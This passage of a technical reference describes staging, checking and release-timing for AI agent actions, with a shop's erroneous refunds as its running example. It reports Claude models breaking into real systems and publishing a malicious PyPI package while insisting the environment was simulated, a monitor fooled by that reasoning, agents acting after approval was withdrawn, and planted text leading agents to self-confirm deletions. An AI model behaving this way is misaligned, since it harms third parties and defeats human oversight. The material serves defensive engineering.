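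2. **Seal.** The software that runs the agent declares the transaction complete, and Atomix accepts no further reads or effects for it.
3. **Check that earlier work has finished.** Atomix waits until no earlier transaction can still change anything this one used.
4. **Settle.** Atomix releases the held effects or discards them.

For stage 3, Atomix numbers its transactions in order. Each resource r, such as a customer's order, has a frontier, which reaches a number only when every transaction with a lower number that touches r has finished. If R(T) is the set of resources that transaction T has used and e(T) is its number, T may settle only when:

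frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

Suppose a customer service agent is already handling order 1042 in transaction 7, and the refund agent is handling the same order in transaction 9. Atomix holds transaction 9 until transaction 7 has finished. If transaction 7 refunded the order, the refund agent's data is out of date, so Atomix aborts transaction 9 and retries it with data that includes the refund. In a test with four agents working on the same orders, Atomix let through no conflicting changes in 100 runs. Locking each call separately let through about five per run, because one agent could change an order between another agent's read and write.

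The shop also has to decide how much to put in one transaction. If it puts in the whole job and a check finds the 60 test charges, Atomix will discard all 200 refunds, including the 140 that customers are owed. With one transaction per customer, containing a refund and its email, the same check would stop the 60 and let the 140 through. Small transactions also limit the damage if a release fails partway. Atomix releases held effects one after another, so if the 121st refund in a large transaction keeps failing, 120 have already gone out, and Atomix can only stop and record which ones.

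To test the hold, Mohammadi and colleagues had agents prepare emails in transactions that then failed for one of five reasons, with 100 trials for each. The table gives the number of emails that went out anyway:

| Method | A tool failed | The agent chose another plan | The data had changed | A check refused | The call timed out | Total of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
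| Compensation alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Atomix, email wrongly classed | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| No protection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |

Every method delivered all 500 valid emails. Compensation did badly because an email can't be unsent, and checkpoint and replay did badly because a retry sends the email again. The fourth row is the most useful warning for the shop, since a single wrong label made Atomix do worse than checkpoint and replay. Two other methods that hold effects also let out no unwanted emails, after Mohammadi and colleagues had written special handling for email. Atomix takes less work than those two, needing about 17 lines of code per tool compared with roughly 30 and 50.

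Atomix has a much smaller advantage, if any, over checkpoint and replay in finishing tasks when tools fail. Mohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 30 simulated customer service tasks, with each tool call having a 30% chance of failing. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or other residue. With checkpoint and replay, it completed 53%, which is one task fewer and not a statistically significant difference. The other methods reached 0 to 7%.

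None of these tests involved a wrong decision like the shop's. Atomix does not evaluate what an action means, and when Mohammadi and colleagues gave it 22 invalid transactions that had no other problems, it released all 22. Developers can attach a check that runs just before settlement, and with a suitable check in place, Atomix released none of them.

### Starting work before the agent asks for it

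Staging can also save time. A coding agent often waits minutes for a test to finish before it can choose its next step. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses that time to guess what the agent will do next. A small model proposes the next tool call, and a second model predicts its result so that the first can propose another. Each proposed call runs in its own shadow copy, where its effects are invisible to the agent and everyone else.

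When the agent later requests a call that TomasuLLM has already run, TomasuLLM checks four things:

- The agent has requested exactly the same call.
- The files and other data that the call read have not changed since.
- The recorded output is intact and follows the tool's rules for a repeatable result.
- The changes it made can still be applied.

If all four conditions hold, the agent gets the result immediately. Otherwise, TomasuLLM discards the shadow copy and runs the call normally. It publishes results only in the order the agent requests them. Calls whose effects a shadow copy can't contain, such as network messages, service restarts and final submissions, never run early.

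TomasuLLM made agents 1.31 times as fast on 100 short coding tasks, 1.35 times on 28 command-line tasks and 1.27 times on 18 very long ones. It solved 41.7% of the short tasks, the same share as ordinary execution. Yu and colleagues checked 4,010 decisions on whether to publish an early result and found none that TomasuLLM had wrongly accepted. It also caught all 20 hidden dependencies they had planted.

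Here, a result is correct if ordinary execution would also have produced it. If the agent decides to refund the wrong 60 customers, TomasuLLM won't prevent the mistake and may make it happen sooner.

### When the agent needs a real answer

Some jobs can't continue while an effect is still queued. Suppose the shop wanted to ask each customer whether they would prefer store credit or a refund. The agent can't choose the next step until the customer replies, which can't happen while the email is still in the outbox. The shop would have to check and release the question first, as a separate transaction, then stage the refund or credit after the reply.

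The agent doesn't have to stay running in the meantime. *FAME* (2026) describes a system that saves the agent's state, shuts the agent down and restores it when the outside service sends its result. Other work may also continue. *Nexus* (2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves a customer's history while it waits for a confirmation, although the action that depends on it still has to wait. At the shop, the agent could work on the checkout fix while customers answer.

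### Enforcing the boundary

Staging protects the shop only from calls that pass through the staging layer. Atomix, for example, controls only calls made through its adapters. If the agent can use a command line and find the shop's payment key, it can send a refund directly to Stripe, bypassing the outbox and every check. Cordon tries to prevent this by running commands in a sandbox that blocks network access by default. When a tool needs the network, Cordon routes its traffic through a local program that allows only approved destinations.

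In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which such a boundary existed only in the instructions. Its Claude models were in security exercises that required them to break into a fictional target. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access, and they broke into real systems.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials leaked from that system to get into more of the company's infrastructure.

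Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup, since the models had been told that nothing was real. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Mythos 5 kept calling its surroundings a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic edited the record to make this evidence clearer, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

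An agent that wrongly believes its actions are staged may therefore take risks it would otherwise avoid, and the shop can't count on it to notice the mistake. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been isolated as intended, though it regards isolation as only one of several layers of protection it needs. For the shop, isolation means the following:

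1. Keep the payment, email and publishing credentials in the service that releases staged effects, where the agent can't read them.
2. Block all network traffic from the agent's environment except to the staging service and approved destinations.
3. Before the agent starts, try to get a message out from inside its environment by every available route, including the command line, to an address that the shop controls. Nothing should arrive.
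4. Log outgoing traffic while the agent works, and repeat the test after every change to the setup.

The last step is easy to neglect. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover any of them until July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search its records.

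## Checking a staged action before release

With the refunds, emails and public notice waiting in the outbox, the shop has to decide which of them to release. Cordon's validation step compares staged effects with a policy, but any check finds only the kinds of mistake it looks for. A thorough check answers four separate questions:

| Question | What a "yes" means for a refund | What can change the answer later |
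|---|---|---|
| Is the action well formed? | It names an existing order and doesn't exceed the charge | A change to the order or payment software |
| Is it what the user wants? | The manager wants this customer to get the money | New instructions |
| Is it still authorized? | A current approval covers exactly this refund | The approval expires, or someone withdraws it |
| Are the facts it rests on still true? | The customer paid twice and hasn't had the money back | A colleague refunds the customer first |

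The 60 wrong refunds would have passed two of these checks, because each was for a real order and the manager had authorized the agent to make refunds. They would have failed the other two, because the manager didn't want to refund people who had paid only once.

### Is the action well formed?

Ordinary software can answer this question without a language model. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a verifier for shell commands, the typed instructions with which an agent operates a computer. It checks three things before a command runs:

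1. The syntax is correct.
2. The program that the command names is installed.
3. The program's help text lists every option in the command.

Althoubi tested the verifier on 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 invalid ones, which a program made by altering valid commands. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, typically in under three milliseconds. The syntax and installation checks caught half of the errors with no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from the option check, because the verifier failed to extract some genuine options from the help text. A runtime can therefore block commands that fail the syntax or installation check, and only warn about unknown options.

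The verifier doesn't check whether a command is a good idea. A similar verifier for refunds would catch a missing order number but none of the shop's 60 mistakes.

### Is it what the user wants?

Some coding agents use a permission checker to decide whether an action is allowed. The checker is usually a separate call to a language model that reads the user's request and the proposed action. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed and blocked 37% of the permitted actions. The corresponding figures were 93% and 10% for Codex, and 80% and 31% for Qwen Code.

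Most of these errors began with an incomplete request. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete outdated files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files and the checker approves, although the test's answer key allows deleting only the user's own files. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Stronger checker models didn't reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, the stronger model reduced them only by refusing to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block.

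The checkers did much better when Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request that limited the task, for example to the user's own files in the development area. The checkers then missed 8 to 26% of the out-of-scope actions, compared with 67 to 92% when they judged the original requests again, and they blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences added, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These results are close to the best case, because Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key and a real user would forget some.

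In a comparison of nine models, adding details about the files, such as who owned them, cut misses from 9% to 1% when the rule was explicit, but misses stayed near 60% without the rule. The shop's manager could have written, "Refund a second charge only if the payment company collected the money." The checker would also need the payment records to apply that rule.

Staging can supply some of this evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, which runs each shell command in a sandbox and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise it restores the earlier state. The same cleanup command may delete temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, and the report shows which files were deleted. In 102 tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool, agents with Caper caused that harm 7.8% of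 the time, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of harmless versions of the same tasks. But its sandbox has no network access, so it can't show what a refund request would do at Stripe.

### Is it still authorized?

A manager can withdraw an approval while an action is waiting, or the agent can change the action after getting approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, which requires that when an effect becomes permanent, at least one complete and current justification covers exactly that effect. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about failures to meet this requirement in three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the product did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something changed, such as someone rewriting the approved script.

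To see whether agents notice such changes themselves, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks on simulated business services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table shows how often the agents completed the task without authority:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
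|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. The first column is partly unfair to the agents, since nothing they could read would have revealed a withdrawn approval. But they also missed changes they could have found by looking again. GPT-5.6 Sol missed eight of 14 such changes, and Sonnet missed nine. When given a status tool, GPT-5.6 Sol checked the state after the change in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in only 12, which probably explains most of the difference between them.

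Even an agent that checks for approval before acting can act after the approval is gone. In another experiment, the approval disappeared between a successful check and the write. Methods that checked first and wrote afterwards made the unauthorized change every time, while methods that checked and wrote in one indivisible step never did.

If different services handle the approval and the payment, a single step can't directly check one and make the other. The approval service can issue a single-use permit for one exact refund, which the payment service uses up as it makes the refund. The permit should expire quickly, because it stays valid even if the manager withdraws the approval.

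A check can also go wrong by combining parts of two approvals. Suppose a manager approves version 7 of the refund list. The agent revises the list, and a second manager approves version 8 but then withdraws that approval. A live approval exists (for version 7), and an approval of the current version exists (the withdrawn one). A program that looks for these two things separately will release the refunds, although no live approval covers version 8. If J is an approval together with the facts behind it, and k is one of the required conditions, the rule is:

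∃J ∀k Holds(J, k)

A single approval must meet every condition, but the faulty program checks only that each condition k is met by some approval J, which may differ between conditions (∀k ∃J Holds(J, k)).

### Are the facts still true?

The simplest way to detect a change is a version number that goes up whenever someone edits a record. But not every edit matters. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, built ShiftGuard, a test that pairs harmful changes with harmless ones in 16 kinds of infrastructure work. In one case, an agent is about to put a validated set of data into use when something changes. Three kinds of guard respond as follows:

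| What changes | Guard on the whole system | Guard on the record's version | Guard on the required conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data fails a new validation | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone updates an audit field in the record | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Someone writes an unrelated note elsewhere | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Across 1,600 harmless changes in a real database, the system-wide guard blocked every action, the version guard blocked 80%, and the condition guard blocked none. When the declared conditions covered the danger, no guard allowed an unsafe write.

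The condition guard depends on someone having listed the right conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards missing from their list, including an expired approval and a used-up quota, and the guard let all five through. The other two guards stopped three of them, but not the two in which the change was in a different table.

For a refund, the shop might require that the payment company collected both charges, that nobody has refunded either one, and that the customer hasn't disputed either with a bank. A new delivery note on the order then wouldn't block the refund. If the order has changed in some other way, the shop could have someone review large refunds again.

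When the shop uses a version number, its own software should record which version the agent read. ShiftGuard also tested using the number the model wrote in its request, and 4.9% of decisions then led to an unsafe write. Some models had written a wrong number that happened to match the new version.

A refusal should also include its reason. Four small models retried an unsafe action after 48.2% of refusals when they learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried after 1.6% of refusals when the refusal included the failed condition and its current value.

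### Repeating the checks at release

Holding an action gives errors time to surface, but approvals and facts can also change during the hold, even within a few seconds. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents that operate a web browser and found that pages often changed while the agents were planning. On the Forbes home page, an advertisement could load over the spot an agent was about to click. Checking the page again just before the click cut the period of risk from seconds to about a tenth of a second.

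A five-hour hold leaves far more time for the list to go out of date. Suppose that each hour, 1% of the 140 customers who are really owed money get it back another way, such as by phoning customer service. After five hours, 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of them will already have their refund. A shop that checked the list only at the start would pay those roughly seven people twice.

Harmless changes also build up while an action waits, so a version guard blocks more correct actions the longer they are held. When the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70% in ShiftGuard's timed tests, the version guard's needless blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts. A long hold is therefore a good reason to check the conditions themselves.

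Staged file edits can go out of date too. If an edit is set to replace lines 40 to 52 and a colleague inserts a line above them, the edit will overwrite the wrong text. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line made such edits silently corrupt 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never changed the wrong place, because they failed unless that text appeared exactly once.

If t is the moment of release, the check on an output o has to establish:

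Checked(o, t) ⇔ WellFormed(o, t) ∧ Wanted(o, t) ∧ Authorized(o, t) ∧ FactsTrue(o, t)

A refund that passes its checks early may still fail them at release. The shop can do the slow work during the hold, such as having someone read the list. At release, it should repeat the quick checks of approvals and facts, in the same step that sends the refund if the service allows this. If the agent has changed the refund since the earlier checks, the shop should start the checks again.

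### Asking a person

A person may know things that nobody wrote down. The engineer recognized the test charges, although neither the manager's request nor the database query mentioned them. A manager can also authorize an exception, which a checking model is not permitted to do.

How well people judge an agent's action depends heavily on what they are shown. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's actions, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attachment contains data from the raw invoices. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions when a conventional prompt briefly described the next action, and 24.2% when the screen showed the original instruction, the exact action and its combined consequence.

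This also reduced approvals of legitimate actions from 91.7% to 85.8% and increased the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds. Most of the improvement came from the additional facts. People who saw the same facts as a plain log approved 32.5% of the unsafe actions, and the remaining difference between the two formats could be due to chance.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. Another group, who set standing rules in advance, blocked about 20 percentage points less of the excessive actions. They had mostly chosen "ask me", and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions when asked. People may have wanted some of the actions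 they approved. In every group, at least 84% of those asked allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had requested the call.

The strongest evidence against routine approval suggests that approving becomes a habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic checker stopped 89%. Testers who had answered at least 50 prompts stopped only about 5%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Yang and colleagues' results show that the same product's checker does much worse when a task's limits are unstated than when a command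 is plainly dangerous.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approval partly to fatigue and pressure to deliver. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts, and in 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear.

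Often nobody is asked to approve an agent's action before it takes effect. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (November 2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues examined MCP servers and their hosts, the applications and development kits that connect agents to them. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools, including those that send messages or move money, have no confirmation step on the server. Of 41 open-source hosts, 32 had no approval step by default. When they paired destructive tools with the 25 hosts that were finished applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. Some server developers had left out confirmation because they expected the host to handle it.

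Some tools require confirmation through an argument such as "confirm=true", but the model can set this itself. In Yao and colleagues' tests, planted text contained an instruction to delete a note. When the text didn't mention the argument, the agents still set it and completed the deletion in 127 of 169 attempts.

If every host asked before using any tool not labeled harmless, the unapproved share would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would face many more unnecessary prompts. Among tools that looked destructive but weren't, the share of pairs that triggered a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

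The shop can avoid most of this burden by asking the manager once about the whole list, with the payment record next to each name. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests people do read the plans, though it may only mean that plans need more changes.

### What false alarms cost

Whether people keep reading also depends on how many of the flagged actions are really wrong. Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions, of which 1% are wrong, and a check catches 90% of the wrong actions but also flags 5% of the right ones:

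- It stops 90 of the 100 errors and lets 10 out.
- It delays 5% of the 9,900 correct actions, or 495.
- It raises 585 flags, of which 90, or about 15%, are real errors.

If p is the share of actions that are wrong, c the share of wrong actions caught and f the share of right actions flagged, the share of flags that are real errors is:

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Correct actions are so common here that 5% of them far outnumber the errors. Published checks have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker with a fast filter, followed by a slower model that reviews only what the filter flags. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, tested a checker for agents that operate ordinary programs on a screen. Applied to the same 10,000 actions, their measured error rates would give these results:

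| Check | Errors stopped | Errors let out | Correct actions delayed | Flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Anthropic, fast filter only | 93 | 7 | 842 | 10% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |
| Ning and colleagues | 77 | 23 | about 680 | 10% |

In Ning and colleagues' own test, almost 90% of the flags were correct, because 44% of the actions were wrong. Anthropic's slower stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets ten more errors through. The 17% miss rate used for that row is imprecise because it comes from only 52 real cases.

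Someone still has to review the 585 flags, which would take more than five hours at the median of 33 seconds each that Hossain and colleagues reported. If the reviewer approved 24.2% of the 90 flagged errors, as the volunteers did with the clearest display, about 22 would get through. Adding the 10 that the check missed, about 32 of the 100 errors would reach the outside world. With the conventional prompt, the total would be about 60. Real reviewers might do worse, because most of these flags would be false alarms, whereas half of the volunteers' cases were unsafe.

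The shop's list is different because 60 of its 200 refunds are wrong. The same check would flag 54 of those and 7 correct refunds, so 89% of the flagged refunds would be wrong. But the 60 errors share one cause, so a check is more likely to catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

### Why a second model adds less than its accuracy suggests

Suppose the shop adds a second model that also catches 90% of errors. If the two models made independent mistakes, the second would catch nine of the ten errors that the first missed. If it made exactly the same mistakes, it would catch none. With miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation of ρ between the misses, the share that both models miss is:

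m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models that judged the same items. Together, they provided about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. If the shop's two models had the same correlation, about 4.5 of the 100 errors, rather than one, would get past both. If either model could hold an action and their false alarms were equally correlated, the number of correct actions delayed would rise from 495 to about 780.

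Choosing a different kind of model helps only partly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't remove the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a cheaper model type built for making decisions got many of the same cases wrong as language models did. These studies tested judgments of text and answers, so the correlations may differ for refunds and deployments.

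Checking the agent with a model from the same provider is especially risky. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge model marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer, and that this often inflates the scores of models from its own provider. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the checker removes one source of shared error. Anthropic's checker receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and it performed worse when it also received the agent's explanations and tool results.

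But if both models read the same misleading data, they can make the same mistake independently. In the shop's database, a test charge looks like a real one, so a second model reading it could easily produce the same 200 names. Comparing the list with the payment company's records avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on recognizing test charges.

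## Setting how long to hold

Once an action has passed its automatic checks, the main reason to keep holding it is that someone may still find an error. We can use a simple model to weigh that chance against the harm caused by the delay.

### A model of the hold

The model is this reference's own illustration. It has four inputs:

- **p** is the chance that the action is wrong.
- **L** is the loss if a wrong action goes out.
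- **c** is the cost of each hour of delay.
- **S(h)** is the chance that an error, if there is one, is still unfound after h hours.

If people cancel every action in which they find an error, the expected cost of holding for h hours is:

C(h) = ch + pL·S(h)

As the hold gets longer, the first term grows and the second shrinks because more errors are found. The model counts the full delay even when somebody finds an error early, but this makes little difference when p is small.

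Suppose that errors surface at a constant rate λ, so that the same fraction of the remaining errors comes to light in every hour. Then S(h) = e^(−λh), and the mean detection time is 1/λ. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero:

c − pLλ·e^(−λh) = 0

Rearranging gives e^(λh) = pLλ/c, and taking logarithms gives the best hold:

h* = (1/λ) ln(pLλ/c)

Holding an action for another hour costs c and saves the expected loss from errors that surface during that hour. This saving starts at a rate of pLλ per hour and falls as fewer errors remain to be found. The hold should end when the saving falls to c. If pLλ is no more than c, the best hold time is zero.

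For example, an agent prepares a $5,000 payment that has a 1% chance of being wrong. Delay costs $2 an hour, and errors take two hours to surface on average, so λ is 0.5 per hour. Releasing the payment immediately has an expected loss of 1% of $5,000, or $50. The best hold is 2 × ln(12.5), or about 5.1 hours. After that hold, 8% of errors remain undetected, so the expected loss from errors falls to $4. Adding $10 for the delay brings the total expected cost to about $14.

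If nobody would ever find 20% of the errors, S(h) becomes 0.2 + 0.8e^(−0.5h). The best hold falls slightly to 4.6 hours, because there are fewer errors to wait for. The cost rises to about $23, including $10 that no hold can remove. The table compares these cases with two others:

| Case | Hold | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | None | $50 |
| Mean detection time of 2 hours | 5.1 hours | $14 |
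| The same, but 20% of errors never surface | 4.6 hours | $23 |
| Mean detection time of 12 minutes | 58 minutes | $2.30 |
| Mean detection time of 2 hours, and compensation recovers 80% of the loss | 1.8 hours | $7.70 |

### Checking faster instead of waiting longer

If nobody checks an action while it is held, the hold only adds delay. S(h) stays at 1, so the expected cost starts at $50 and rises by $2 an hour. Finding an error helps only if somebody cancels the action. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. A deviation was flagged in 29 of them, but no response fully removed the error.

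Some blockchain systems could fail in this way. An optimistic rollup processes transactions away from the main blockchain and accepts each result unless somebody proves it wrong within a challenge period, usually seven days. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) analyses the "verifier's dilemma": if errors never occur, checkers earn nothing and have no reason to keep checking. Two remedies are to plant deliberate mistakes and to hide rewards that only a real check would find. The shop could put a few deliberately wrong refunds into the outbox, block their release, and see how soon anyone notices.

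Detecting errors faster helps more than holding payments longer. Doubling the company's hold to about ten hours would raise the expected cost from $14 to $20.50, because few errors remain undetected after the first five hours. Cutting the mean detection time from two hours to 12 minutes would lower the cost to $2.30, so a check that did this would be worth almost $12 per payment.

How soon a check finds an error depends on how often it runs. *The Agent Board* (2026) notes that a periodic check finds an event after half an interval on average, so finding errors in an average of 12 minutes requires a check every 24 minutes that always recognises the error. An automatic monitor may need many readings to distinguish a real problem from chance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent that will exceed its borrowing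 limit in 20 seconds. A monitor that takes a reading every tenth of a second detects the problem after about 3.5 seconds on average. With a reading every 30 seconds, the same formula gives about 17.5 minutes, which is far too late.

Slower detection calls for a longer hold only up to a point. In the payment example, the best hold is about nine hours when detection takes nine hours on average. When detection takes 25 hours on average, the best hold is zero, because even the first hour of waiting saves no more than the $2 it costs. A company in that position needs a better check rather than a longer hold.

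L should exclude whatever compensation recovers and include the cost of compensating. If the company expects to recover $4,000 of a wrong $5,000 payment at no cost, L is $1,000 and the best hold falls to 1.8 hours. If it expects to recover 92% of the payment, the best hold is zero. For an email that discloses a customer's data, L stays nearly the same because compensation recovers little of the loss.

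The agent's own waiting adds little to c if the runtime handles it well. *The Agent Board* compares three ways for an agent to wait:

- **Repeated checks** require a model call each time. Each call also includes a longer history, so the total cost grows with the square of the number of checks.
- **An open tool call** costs only one call but usually times out within minutes.
- **Stopping and resuming** costs two calls, however long the wait.

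With the last method, c is mainly the harm the delay does to the company and its customers, but it also includes the risk that a sound action goes out of date, as in the tests by Zheng and colleagues.

Rough estimates of p, L and c are good enough, because the formula uses their logarithm. Doubling L lengthens the company's hold by only 1.4 hours. An error in the detection rate may also do limited harm. If the mean detection time is really four hours, a 5.1-hour hold costs $24.20, compared with $22.70 for the best hold of 7.3 hours.

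### The same choice in software testing and maintenance

Software companies face a similar decision when they choose how long to test a program before shipping it. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a rule that Dalal and Mallows published in 1988. In the letters used above, L is the extra cost of fixing a bug after release, c is the cost of another day of testing and delay, and λ is the rate at which testers find each bug. If they have found k bugs by day t, they should stop once:

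(c/L) × (e^(λt) − 1)/λ ≥ k

If the company knows the average number of bugs N in advance, it can replace k with the number it expects to have found by day t. The rule then gives a stopping time of (1/λ) ln(NLλ/c), which is the hold formula with N in place of p. The expected number of errors left at release, c/(Lλ), is also the same as for the hold.

One advantage of the testing rule over a fixed hold is that it uses what the testers find along the way. If they have found many bugs by a given day, they should test for longer. Likewise, if the engineer finds several unrelated errors in the first hour of reading a list, p is probably higher than the shop assumed and the hold should be longer.

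*When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), which studies when to raise an alert about a failing agent, proves that a higher cost of delay never makes the best policy wait longer. The proof holds for any pattern of incoming evidence, provided the policy makes the best use of it, so the result doesn't depend on a constant detection rate.

Maintenance engineers have studied a related problem since the 1980s. In their delay-time models, a machine develops a hidden defect and fails some time later, unless an inspection before then prevents the failure. The main difference is that the machine continues to deteriorate before the inspection, whereas a hold postpones the harm. *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019) notes that most of these models are too complex for an exact formula and need numerical methods. It also considers equipment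 that crews can reach only at certain times, such as offshore wind turbines. Holds have the same difficulty when a reviewer reads the outbox only in the morning.

### When errors surface unevenly

Obvious errors may surface within minutes and obscure ones after months. For any such pattern, let g(h) be the chance per hour that an error surfaces at time h. Another moment of holding is worth its cost while:

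pL·g(h) > c

Suppose that 90% of errors surface after half an hour on average, and the other 10% after 15.5 hours on average. The mean is still two hours, but the best hold falls from 5.1 hours to 2.0, and the cost falls to $9.20. Holding longer than that to catch the slow errors saves only about 28 cents an hour. A company that knew only the mean would hold for 5.1 hours and pay $13.70.

Security patches follow this pattern. Installing a patch immediately risks breaking a working system, but waiting leaves the system open to attack. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) examined 112 patches, 20 of which were later revised or withdrawn. The first notice of a problem came after a median of 17.5 days, but the mean was 64.2 days and the longest delay was 500 days. If problems had come to light at a constant rate with that mean,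 the median would have been about 44 days.

Beattie and colleagues recommended waiting 10 or 30 days, because the discovery of faulty patches slowed noticeably at both points. Such a slowdown is a sensible place to end a hold, because the best hold length stays the same across a wide range of losses from delay. But 20 faulty patches are too few to locate either point precisely.

The total cost of patching is lowest when the risk of a bad patch is falling as fast as the risk of an attack is rising. Beattie and colleagues would, in theory, patch when the two risks are equal, which may be at a different time. In the payment example, the two curves cross at 3.8 hours, where the cost is $15.10, only $1.00 above the minimum of $14.10.

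A long tail also means that no reasonable hold covers every case. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) simulated agents that waited to see whether a request that had timed out would still go through. When the delays had a long tail, waiting an hour was enough in only 82% of cases.

If errors surface only at a scheduled check, the hold should last until just after it. Suppose someone checks the company's payments at hour four and catches 90% of the errors. A hold that ends just after the check costs $13, made up of $8 for the delay and $5 in remaining risk. A three-hour hold costs $56, which is more than releasing the payment at once, because it adds delay without catching any errors. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) reports a similar result for computers that save their state regularly. When detecting a fault takes longer than the usual interval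 between checkpoints, the best interval is slightly longer than the detection time.

If a check is scheduled, the company has to compare total costs at each possible release time. Looking only one hour ahead gives the wrong answer, because holding an action saves nothing until the check takes place.

More rounds of checking can also make an action worse if each round changes it. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) recommends that agents stop checking and correcting their own work when the expected gain from another round falls below a set minimum. It shows that the share of answers a checker approves can keep rising after the share that is correct has begun to fall.

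### Deadlines, late fees and batches

Delay often costs little until a particular moment and then a great deal. Suppose the company loses a $20 discount if it pays after a cutoff:

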